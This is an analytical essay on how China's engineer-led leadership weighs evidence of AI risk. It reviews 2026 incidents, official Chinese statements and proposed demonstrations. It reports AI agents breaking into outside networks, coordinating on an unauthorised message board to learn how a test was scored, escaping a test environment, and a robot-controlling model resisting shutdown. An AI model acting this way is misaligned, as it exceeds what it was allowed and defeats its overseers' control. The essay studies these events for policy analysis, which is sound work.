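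Comparisons like this can mislead, because a country that already wants reform may choose a different sort of leader. Timothy Besley, Jose Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol (2011) tried to avoid this problem in *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, using data on more than 1,000 leaders from 1875 to 2004. They looked at leaders who left office because of natural death or terminal illness, since the timing of such departures has little to do with the economy. Growth fell more after highly educated leaders left office this way than after less educated ones did, and education may be part of the reason. They concluded that educated leaders were better for growth.

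Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu challenged that conclusion in *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016). Using data on national leaders, close elections to the US Congress and audits of Brazilian mayors, they found that politicians with degrees did not govern more prosperous countries or pass more bills, and were no less corrupt. Besley and colleagues measured how much education leaders had, not what they studied, so a chemical engineer and a lawyer with equivalent degrees would count the same.

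None of these studies measures what a leader finds convincing. A scientist in office might favour free trade because of friends, party or generation rather than scientific training, and might judge a frightening experiment the same way a lawyer would.

### Why the party promoted engineers

Even if engineers in the Politburo behaved differently from their colleagues, their training might not be the cause. The party did not choose engineers at random, and the qualities that got them promoted could also explain how they govern.

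An analyst says in the South China Morning Post's *Chen Xi* that Deng Xiaoping brought technocrats into the leadership in the 1980s partly to weaken the traditional political forces. Chen oversaw senior appointments for much of Xi Jinping's rule and had studied chemical engineering with him at Tsinghua. Such ties make it hard to tell whether an official rose because of a technical degree or because of the people he met while getting it.

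Andreas argues that China's technocrats grew out of two formerly rival groups, the old educated families and the new Communist officials. The Cultural Revolution attacked both, which pushed them together, and Tsinghua trained many of their children to be "red and expert", meaning politically reliable and technically skilled. Its graduates had spent years in party organizations as well as in laboratories.

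Xi had his own reasons to promote aerospace executives. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says he prefers people who have long been loyal to him and have a record of delivering what he asks for. It also notes that aerospace engineers had relatively little contact with local officials and interest groups. They therefore probably arrived in provincial posts with few allies who could obstruct him. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Jinping Has Further Boosted the Military-Industrial Group of China* argues that such officials differ significantly from other technocrats and that researchers should study them separately.

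In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu tested competing explanations for how Central Committee members rose through the ranks. Ties to top leaders, educational qualifications and the revenue a province collected all helped, but strong economic growth did not. A degree can therefore help a career as a credential, whether or not it changes how its holder thinks.

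In the South China Morning Post article *China's Communist Party looks to science cadres to help push back*, one analyst said that officials with science backgrounds were "generally more down-to-earth" than others. His evidence was that the aerospace group had met its targets for the space programme. But Xi promoted people who had met targets, so we would expect this record even if engineering had no effect on character. Officials promoted for meeting Xi's goals may also be the least likely to tell him that one of those goals, such as spreading AI through the economy, is dangerous.

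### How officials respond to evidence

Experiments can separate the effect of evidence from the effect of selection, because the researcher decides who sees which evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Jonas Hjort and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments, which covered 2,150 municipalities in Brazil. In the first, mayors and other officials chose to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. On average, they did not care whether a study came from a rich country or a poor one.

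In the second experiment, the researchers told a random group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters, without any physical demonstration. But the policy was cheap, easy and in a mayor's interest, unlike slowing down AI.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked policymakers and other participants at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops to predict the effects of development programmes, then showed them results and asked again. Participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was, so an imprecise estimate could change their beliefs nearly as much as a precise one.

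The first bias would lead China's leaders to give more weight to reports of new AI abilities than to reports of new dangers. The second could make one vivid demonstration, physical or software, as persuasive as a hundred careful trials. In a related experiment, *Weighing the Evidence*, Vivalt, Coville and Sampada KC found that policymakers would accept a noticeably less effective programme if a local expert recommended it. This suggests that China's leaders would find Chinese messengers more convincing than American ones, but not necessarily that they would find physical evidence more convincing than software evidence.

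Engineers may still make such mistakes, because technical skill can also help people defend what they already believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) surveyed about 1,500 American adults for *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*. The gap in perceived climate risk between people with opposing cultural values was widest among the most scientifically literate and numerate. If people disagreed because they did not understand the science, the gap should have been narrowest in that group.

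A survey can't show how this happens, so Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment for *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They gave 1,111 Americans a table of results that was easy to misread. They told some people that it showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others that it showed whether a gun ban reduced crime. Numerate people interpreted the skin cream results better than less numerate people did. With the gun ban, they did much better only when the correct answer suited their politics. Attempts to replicate this finding have had mixed results, so it is less certain than the survey finding.

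This research suggests that technically trained Chinese officials would be good at finding real flaws in an American experiment, and might search harder for them if the conclusion were unwelcome. They might give less scrutiny to a Chinese result that supported the government's AI plans. But the way American voters reason about guns is a poor guide to how the Politburo reasons, and Chinese officials have professional reasons to get some answers right. None of these experiments compared engineers with other officials, or physical evidence with software evidence.

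### The missile scientist and the one-child policy

The closest Chinese precedent is the work of Song Jian, a missile scientist whose computer projections helped persuade the leadership to limit most couples to one child. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh spent about twenty years researching the episode. *Just One Child* (University of California Press) summarizes her conclusion that "a handful of leading aerospace engineers" took over population policy between 1978 and 1980.

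Song had trained in the Soviet Union and specialized in cybernetics, the mathematics of controlling machines. In that field, an engineer describes how a system such as a missile changes over time, then calculates the adjustments that will bring it to a target. Song treated the population as the system and the number of births per woman as the control. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that the formulas were identical and only the inputs changed.

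Song's group projected China's population a century ahead and found that it would pass four billion by 2080 if women went on having three children each. The projections made one child per couple look like a technical necessity. Most Chinese population specialists still did their calculations by hand, while Song could use the defence industry's computers.

The leaders had little else to go on when they judged his work. *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), a review from *Science* carried by the UC Irvine School of Social Sciences, describes Song as a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser, whose backing helped him gain influence. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003), Greenhalgh traces the policy's core ideas to Western science. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she says that Song "boldly and arbitrarily" adapted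 the work of the Club of Rome, an international group known for its computer forecasts of global collapse. Alarming foreign ideas thus reached China's leaders through a scientist they had reason to trust.

Song persuaded Chinese leaders with curves on paper about a disaster that lay decades away, which is strong evidence against the claim that they need to see something happen in the physical world. It is weaker evidence about leaders trained as engineers, because few of those he persuaded had a technical education. Most were veterans of the revolution who wanted to modernize the country and respected science. The physical success of his missiles may also have given him authority that made his calculations in another field more believable.

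Greenhalgh may give Song too much credit. Birth rates had been falling steeply since the early 1970s under an earlier official campaign, and by late 1978 the party was already telling couples that one child was best and two were the most they should have. Senior leaders had begun to favour a one-child rule before Song's projections circulated widely in 1980. As with AlphaGo and the AI plan, the evidence seems to have strengthened a policy that was already taking shape. It also supported the leaders' goal of faster growth in income per person. They might have been much less receptive to a projection showing that China should slow its economy.

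China also had no reliable population data at the time, and the projection of four billion used a birth rate that was already out of date. Liang Zhongtang, a critic from outside the missile programme, argued in key meetings that rural families would find a limit of one child unthinkable. Song's side won, with calculations that left out the suffering enforcement would cause. Chinese demographers petitioned the government to relax the policy from 2004, but it did not allow all couples a second child until 2016.

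Officials who know this history have good reason to distrust a famous scientist's projection of catastrophe. Like Song's projections, forecasts of an intelligence explosion are sensitive to their assumptions, and a small change in the assumed rate of improvement can move the predicted date by years. A Chinese scientist presenting such a forecast should give officials the model itself, let them change the assumptions, and include the strongest objections from someone like Liang.

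## How Beijing reacted when AI systems broke into real networks in 2026

In 2026 AI systems broke into real computer networks several times, and the companies that built them admitted it. Nobody staged these break-ins to persuade Beijing, and Chinese officials published their views on AI risk both before and after them, so the year is a natural test of whether cyber evidence persuades those officials. The test is rough because Trump and Xi also met three times that year and alarm about AI spread across the United States in September.

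### The incidents

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, and governments worried about what users could do with the models. In July Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that one of them had worked with a single researcher and found a serious flaw in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. The model took 60 hours to find the flaw, after experts had examined HAWK for two years.

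In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of agents, which it believed it had isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board nobody had authorised, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

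Other laboratories soon reported incidents of their own. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems during tests. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins.

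China had its own case in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. More favourably for China, the report also said that Hugging Face had used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai to analyse the July intrusion, because American models' tighter restrictions made them less useful for the work.

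Mythos is evidence that AI is powerful and that people could do great harm with it, while the Hugging Face agents are evidence that AI can act against its operators. The example Chinese officials cite is therefore some indication of which danger they believe is real.

### From the spring talks to Xi's speech in July

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China announced a new AI dialogue between the two governments. Two months later, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that it was "still taking shape". The spring talks show that both governments wanted a channel, but they are poor evidence that either was frightened.

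Also in May, two months before any agent attacked Hugging Face, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. Reuters reports that these identify "operational loss of control" as a risk, along with data poisoning and software flaws. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions.

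At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi asked how people should get along with machines that think, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always" under human control. Rebecca Arcesati considers the speech his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She noticed that he also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks. An inherent risk could be a fault in the model itself, which would suggest some worry about AI behaving unpredictably.

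Arcesati was not convinced that Xi meant the same thing by "human control" as Western researchers do. The day before, the party's main theory journal had published an essay that seemed to define it more broadly, as keeping human judgment and power intact in an age of AI. Within a day of the speech, *Xinhua*'s commentary *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) repeated most of Xi's sentence on risk but replaced "always under human control" with the vaguer stock phrase "safe and controllable".

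Lu gave more weight to the speech's structure. Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of a speech or mention it in a list, but Xi put it near the front. Xi had also discussed it at length a few days earlier at a national science conference. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more testing of models before release as a result, but noted that Xi had recommitted China to open-source AI in the same speech.

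The Hugging Face break-in probably had little to do with Xi's speech. OpenAI dated one part of the break-in, in which agents got into its own research computers, to 19 July, two days after Xi spoke. Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, and METR's account came out in August. Xi's drafters may have been thinking about Mythos, since DigiChina says China and the United States were already taking tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures over each other's best models, but no published account connects Mythos with the speech.

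### The State Security minister's six risks

On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration. His response matters more for this question than Xi's because his ministry deals with foreign hacking. JRJ's *人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) lists, in Chinese, the six risks he identified.

1. Political security. More than 500 million people in China used AI products by June, and "hostile forces" could use deepfakes and bots to spread rumours and stir up opposition.
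2. Hacking. AI is making it much easier to find flaws in software and write malicious code.
3. Espionage. Foreign agencies use AI to collect Chinese secrets, and careless Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign products.
4. Monopoly. Countries that are ahead use export controls and closed models to keep others behind.
5. Social order. Biased algorithms and automated decisions create problems that the law has not caught up with.
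6. War. AI is changing how armies gather intelligence and choose targets, as in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran.

On hacking, Chen wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a new phase marked by "vulnerability industrialization, fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI" (translation quoted in Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The minister was reacting to what the models could do. Martin notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China.

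Chen's ministry has dealt with foreign hackers for decades, yet he described these models as a "disruptive upgrade" that put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. This suggests that Beijing sees AI hacking as different from earlier hacking. Chen didn't need a physical demonstration involving a robot or chemical plant to be convinced, or at least to say so in print.

Chen seems to have drawn a narrow lesson, however, because a person is behind the harm in every case he describes. None of the six headings is about an AI system that acts against its operators. In the passage on hacking, he names two American products but leaves out the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known case of agents doing something nobody had asked them to do. Even when he discusses an agent, a popular open-source tool nicknamed "Lobster", he worries that outsiders could take control of it remotely.

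Chen's figures stop in June 2026, so he or his staff probably drafted much of the essay before the details of the July attack were known, which may explain why he left it out. As a minister, he could also have had diplomatic reasons not to mention it a fortnight before Xi went to Washington. But Chinese regulations already mentioned loss of control, so Chen could have raised that risk without citing the Hugging Face attack.

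Chen's remedy was more governance and more AI. The essay, which the former American diplomat David Cowhig translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), opens by describing innovation as the driving force and security as the "baseline requirement". Chen wanted a system for preventing and controlling AI risks to be set up quickly. Its purpose, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), was the healthy and orderly development of the technology.

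### "Warning shots" and a national triumph

A week after Chen's essay, AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reported that the hacking ability of the best models was changing how Beijing saw the dangers of AI. The article said Chinese policymakers had until then concentrated on immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety.

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI in Beijing, called such incidents "warning shots". He said they had pushed AI up the government's list of priorities, along with jumps in AI's abilities and the worrying speed at which it was automating its own development. Tse's organisation works on AI safety, so he has an interest in the subject becoming a higher priority. He added that Beijing still sees AI as something like electricity or the car, which a state can manage with regulation, rather than as a "god-in-a-box".

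Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology fund, told AFP that agents acting without human oversight "would rank very high" among the Chinese government's worries about cybersecurity. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thought both governments were developing a more realistic view of the risks and a greater sense of urgency. He also said China feared "security" would become a tool for restricting its technology. None of the three speaks for the government, but Tse and Sun work in Beijing and meet people who do.

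Some Chinese writers saw hacking skill as an achievement. On 23 September, Zhou Li (2026) celebrated three Chinese companies that had caught up with the Americans in *从技术变革到全球治理*, an article for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club. Among their successes, Zhou listed that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 on a cybersecurity test, beating Mythos 5 and ranking first in the world. According to Zhou, Z.ai had also published the model for anyone to download. Ten days before the article appeared, the state security minister had named Mythos as a danger to the country.

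The two reactions are compatible. An official who fears an American weapon has a reason to welcome a Chinese one, as critics of staged hacking would predict. Xi's diplomacy was consistent with that response. Around the time Chen's essay appeared, Xi was proposing an open-source AI community to the BRICS group of large developing countries, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in *ШІ загрожує безпеці Китаю* (2026). A government that thought its best models might soon be uncontrollable would be unlikely to want to share them.

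### The Washington summit and a borrowed word

Xi met Trump in Washington in the last full week of September. The Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that the two held "in-depth discussions" on AI, and the governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue with a session in November, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), from the trade site ChinaTechNews.

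The White House called it a dialogue on superintelligence, but the two sides had not necessarily agreed to discuss the most extreme danger. Trump had decided to rename artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" throughout the federal government, and his officials used the new term in place of "AI" when they briefed reporters on the summit (*Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). On 29 September he signed an order that gave regulators 60 days to define the term.

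Beijing politely went along with Trump's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson said China "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the American wording. When Chinese diplomats use the word "superintelligence" with Americans, including in later joint statements, they may only be following the American wording out of courtesy.

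### Moonshot cuts its model's hacking skills

On 23 October Moonshot released a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Of all the Chinese responses in 2026, this came closest to restraint, because a company in a close race deliberately weakened a capability that customers might pay for.

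Even Moonshot's restrained version scored almost two and a half times as high as the previous model, which had scored 33 percent on the same test. On 4 November the company published the weights, which lets other people train the model further and put back some of what Moonshot had left out. It is not known whether a regulator asked for the cut. Schaefer had predicted in July that Beijing would tighten the rules on what companies could release, and Kimi K3's behaviour in the British test had embarrassed Moonshot. Removing attack material helps against users with bad intentions, but it does little to stop a model from working around its restrictions without a user asking it to.

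A week earlier, the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases. In July, when such controls were only a rumour, Arcesati had wondered whether the motive was fear of what the models might do or fear of losing Chinese know-how. The exemption suggests the motive was protecting know-how, because a dangerous model is still dangerous after it is made public.

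### *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion"

Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (2026) was the strongest Chinese statement of the year. It appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal.

Qing Yuan sets out four challenges: the technology improves itself and is hard to predict, security risks cross borders, poor countries are falling behind, and cultures disagree about ethics. Qing ends the part on security by warning that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. Qing writes that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from human expectations and might even threaten human survival, and that no country could deal with such risks alone.

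The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, is slightly ambiguous, and jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it more loosely as "intelligence burst". But the context supports the stronger translation, because Qing has already said that advanced agents show signs of continuous "self-evolution" and that existing tests cannot predict the limits of their abilities.

The warning is one sentence long and gives no example. Qing does give examples for the other security risks, including forged recordings of politicians and a series of attacks in 2026 in which criminals used AI to penetrate the water and electricity systems of several cities. These are cases of misuse, and the infrastructure attacks also threaten physical services. An advocate of physical demonstrations could point out that Qing chose attacks on water and electricity systems as a concrete example. However, the article names no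 cities or companies in any of its examples, so the omission of Hugging Face may reflect house style.

Qing's proposals are much milder than the diagnosis. Qing wants "red lines" that nobody may cross, but does not say what they are, and wants industry to have room to experiment. The key sentence on safety repeats Xi's July speech nearly word for word, including the objection to countries that put their own security above everyone else's. Qing would begin cooperation on topics of "low sensitivity", such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and build trust from there. Qing ends by comparing AI to a "thousand-li horse", a legendary steed that humanity must learn to ride.

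Cooperation on weather forecasts is a less urgent proposal than the survival warning would lead a reader to expect. One explanation is that Qing does not believe the warning very strongly. Another, found in the article itself, is that the easy topics are meant as a way around the mistrust between the great powers, which Qing complains has blocked progress on military AI and joint risk assessment.

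### "Joint guardrails" in Shenzhen

Three days after the article appeared, Xi and Trump met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs, who collected these remarks, found that China's short record of the meeting gave little more detail.

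If Bessent described the agreement accurately, it goes further than the one Xi made with Biden in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It still sets no limit on how capable an AI system may become. Nearly everything known about the guardrails comes from the American side, so it is better evidence of what Trump believed he had heard than of what Xi had accepted.

### What each response accepted

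The table sorts the Chinese responses by which of the four claims about AI's dangers they accept. "Not stated" means the claim appears in neither the published wording nor the main reports of it.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Powerful | Misuse | Acts against operators | Superintelligence could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Guidelines on AI agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| 17 July | Xi's speech in Shanghai | Yes | Yes | Probably | Not stated |
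| 13 September | Chen Yixin's essay | Yes | Yes | Not one of the six risks | Not stated |
| 26 September | Foreign ministry on the Washington summit | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| 16 October | Draft export controls | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| 23 October | Moonshot's change to its training data | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| 16 November | Qing Yuan in *Qiushi* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a possibility |
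| 19 November | Xi and Trump in Shenzhen | Yes | Not stated | Possibly | Not stated |

Chinese officials acknowledged the risk of misuse early and often, but they have not moved steadily toward acknowledging the risk of disobedient AI. The regulators' May guidelines address disobedience more clearly than the spy chief's September essay, even though the break-ins happened between the two. Only Qing Yuan goes as far as the last claim, and he does so in a commentary in a party journal, whereas the guidelines bind companies in practice.

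### Did the break-ins change what Beijing wrote?

Much of the *Qiushi* warning had appeared in earlier documents. In September 2024 a framework issued under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance said it could not be ruled out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence. Reuters found that an expert had later explained on the regulator's website that the new principle of preventing loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Those documents come close to saying that AI could escape everyone's control, and at least the first two predate the 2026 incidents.

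By November 2026, the idea had appeared in *Qiushi*, which far more officials read than read technical frameworks. The claim had also moved into the present tense. The framework described what future AI might do, whereas Qing wrote that frontier models *already* showed signs of slipping their constraints. AI agents had been breaking into companies over the summer, which presumably made the present tense seem reasonable. This is the best evidence that the incidents affected how Beijing describes loss of control, though it rests on one short sentence.

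An article published in *People's Daily* on 26 August helps to date the change. In *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, Chen Zhimin (2026) quotes Xi's line about human control and explains it to mean that algorithms must not replace human value judgments and technology must not become a tool for manipulating society. This explanation concerns what people do with AI, although the article appeared weeks after the Hugging Face attack in July. If that attack had transformed official thinking by itself, the article should show some trace of it. Two authors writing for different purposes can't support a strong comparison, but the difference between them suggests looking at what happened in September and October.

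So much happened in September that it is hard to tell what Beijing was reacting to. On 8 September three Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI out of human control could destroy humanity within the decade. Within two days the Global Times had relayed the warning to Chinese readers, in a report translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026). On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed him (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). Qing Yuan could have taken the idea of an intelligence explosion directly from this debate.

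Chen Yixin's essay is easier to separate from the American alarm. It came out one day after Amodei's, which is too soon for a reply. *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's report, says Bloomberg saw no sign that the timing was coordinated. Chen names Mythos and says what is new about it, so his essay links cyber evidence to his conclusion about as directly as public documents ever do.

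*Qiushi* may instead have taken its wording from Chinese companies. Two weeks before the article, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie described AI that improves itself as a critical route to artificial general intelligence and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). An editor in Beijing would find a warning from a leading Chinese developer easier to use than one from Anthropic.

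Lu offers another explanation, which would apply even if no AI system had broken into anything. When Chinese models were far behind, officials treated the safety of the most advanced systems as a distant problem for someone else. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, the problem is theirs too, and a country that wants to lead on AI must show foreign governments that it shares their worries. Events in 2026 fit this explanation well. Xi spoke about loss of control at a conference where China was launching a new international AI organisation, and Moonshot announced a powerful model at the same time.

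The summits also gave officials a reason to look responsible, and *Qiushi* published its warning three days before Xi met Trump. If the article had been written only for that meeting, editors could have dropped the warning afterwards. Instead, the journal's website repeated it word for word on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) and put the proposals in a companion piece, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). A reprint takes little effort, but somebody in the party's press still thought the warning was worth repeating after the meeting.

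These causes are also hard to separate from the incidents. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one reason for his alarm, so it may have influenced Beijing through the American debate. The attack may also have made Chinese developers more willing to discuss oversight. Judging by the dates, I think Mythos changed what the security services wrote about misuse, and the break-ins heightened a worry about control that regulators had held since at least 2024.

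### A real shift, or regime security

The main evidence for a real shift is the *Qiushi* article. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan ranks it above anything else on existential risk in a Chinese outlet of similar authority. Thompson recalls that several AI experts had long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", but an article about an intelligence explosion in the party's own journal is hard to reconcile with that view.

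Officials across the country read the Party journal *Qiushi* to learn what they can safely say. After November 2026, a ministry researcher who wanted money to study loss of control could quote it, which would make the request harder for a cautious superior to refuse. This could matter even if Qing Yuan was expressing only the journal's view.

Other observers think the Communist Party is mainly worried about what AI could do to its hold on politics. The French journal Le Grand Continent argued this in the introduction to its translation of Chen's essay, *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026). Chen's order of risks supports this view, since rumours and hostile propaganda come before attacks on infrastructure. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, noted that Beijing warned that AI threatened stability and dismissed the idea of slowing down in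 the same few days.

The party's concern for regime security also gives it an unusually strong reason to fear losing control of AI, since it tolerates no rival power at home. But nearly everything China did about AI in 2026 was suited to fighting propaganda and foreign hackers, and no Chinese official proposed limits on the most capable systems, including China's own.

That silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because Xi had no partner for such a proposal. On 26 September, just after the Washington summit, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the fear of AI to other "hoaxes". Asked about working with China, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Even a Chinese leader who fully believed the *Qiushi* warning would have had little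 to gain that autumn by offering to slow down first.

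## Physical and scientific demonstrations that have been proposed or carried out

In 2026 Beijing reacted mainly to hacking and to what Americans said about it. Over roughly the same period, biologists made working viruses that AI had designed, engineers put language models in charge of robots, and a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Few of these people were trying to persuade a government, but their results can still serve as evidence. Chinese scientists could check some of these results much more easily than a report of hacking.

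### AI-designed viruses

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect only bacteria. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, released *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, the first report of working phage genomes written entirely by AI. *Science* published the final version in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll, Li and colleagues, 2026).

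The researchers used the Evo models, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They made nearly 300 of the models' designs, and 16 yielded working viruses, according to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* reports that some infected *E. coli* bacteria at least as well as the natural phage they were based on. A mixture of the new phages also killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one.

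This demonstration is very physical, since a microbiologist in Beijing could watch the viruses clear a dish of bacteria. Chinese laboratories also have the skills to make and test their own designs, so nobody would have to rely on American samples.

The result mainly supports the claim that AI is powerful. It also hints at the potential for misuse, and Drug Target Review noted the biosecurity concerns about designing whole genomes. But researchers chose the natural phage, made the DNA and ran the tests, and the models produced what they had asked for. A Chinese health official might mainly see a new treatment for drug-resistant infections, and so a reason to fund more of this work.

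An audience could also conclude too much about larger viruses. CAS points out that as genomes get longer, the number of designs researchers must build and test rises steeply, much faster than the computing needed to generate the designs.

A more frightening version of the demonstration would have to use a virus that infects people, and no responsible scientist would do that to make a point, because an accident could start an outbreak. China and the United States both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing biological agents without a peaceful justification, and a virus made to alarm a government would be hard to justify as peaceful. Chinese generals might also conclude that American laboratories were working on biological weapons.

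### Gaps in DNA screening

Companies that sell custom DNA use software to check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. A team led by Microsoft tested that software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). They used AI tools to design altered versions of dangerous proteins on a computer, and thousands of the designs passed the checks.

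Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that the team worked with four DNA companies on the tests and repairs. The repaired software caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports. The researchers never made the proteins, so nobody knows whether the altered versions would have worked.

Although the danger is biological, this is software evidence, and it supports the claim about misuse. Its best feature as a model for Beijing is that the researchers went to the defenders before they went to the public. Chinese scientists could run the same kind of test on the software that Chinese DNA companies use. Officials would find a weakness in their own country's defences harder to dismiss than a warning about another country's.

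A repair can make the problem look solved, though, as it did when Tencent fixed the flaw in WeChat. One outside expert who commented for the Science Media Centre thought the harder task would be predicting dangerous proteins that do not exist yet.

### Novices in a laboratory

AI models score higher than experts on tests about some laboratory problems. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether the models also help beginners work with real equipment. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modelled the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

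Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) finished the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. People in the AI group also tended to get further before they failed. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

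This trial would have reassured an official in Beijing who insisted on physical proof, and the test scores would have been more worrying. But only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could not rule out a doubling of the success rate, and the models are now well over a year old.

The trial may be more useful for the credibility it gives the people who ran it. Because they reported little danger the first time, they would be easier to believe if they repeated the trial with 2026 models and found a large effect. Chinese scientists could also run the trial with Chinese models, though it would take months and a suitable laboratory. The trial becomes harder to justify ethically as models improve, because a strong effect would mean it had taught dangerous skills to dozens of beginners.

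### Robots that resist or misbehave

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes the physical demonstration that comes closest to showing loss of control. A language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to stop a person from shutting it down. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer but did not eliminate it.

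The meaning of the robot's behaviour is disputed. Palisade, an American research group, reported similar behaviour in virtual tests. According to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained that behaviour better than self-preservation did. A sceptical engineer would raise the same objection to the robot test, because a model told both to finish a job and to stop may simply have given the job priority.

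The best answer to that objection is that explicit instructions did not end the behaviour, but this finding comes from the simulated trials. The robot makes the problem easy to picture, but the strongest evidence still comes from software. Chinese laboratories could produce both kinds of evidence, since Chinese companies sell robot dogs and publish capable models. Doubters could try to remove every ambiguity from the instructions before the test.

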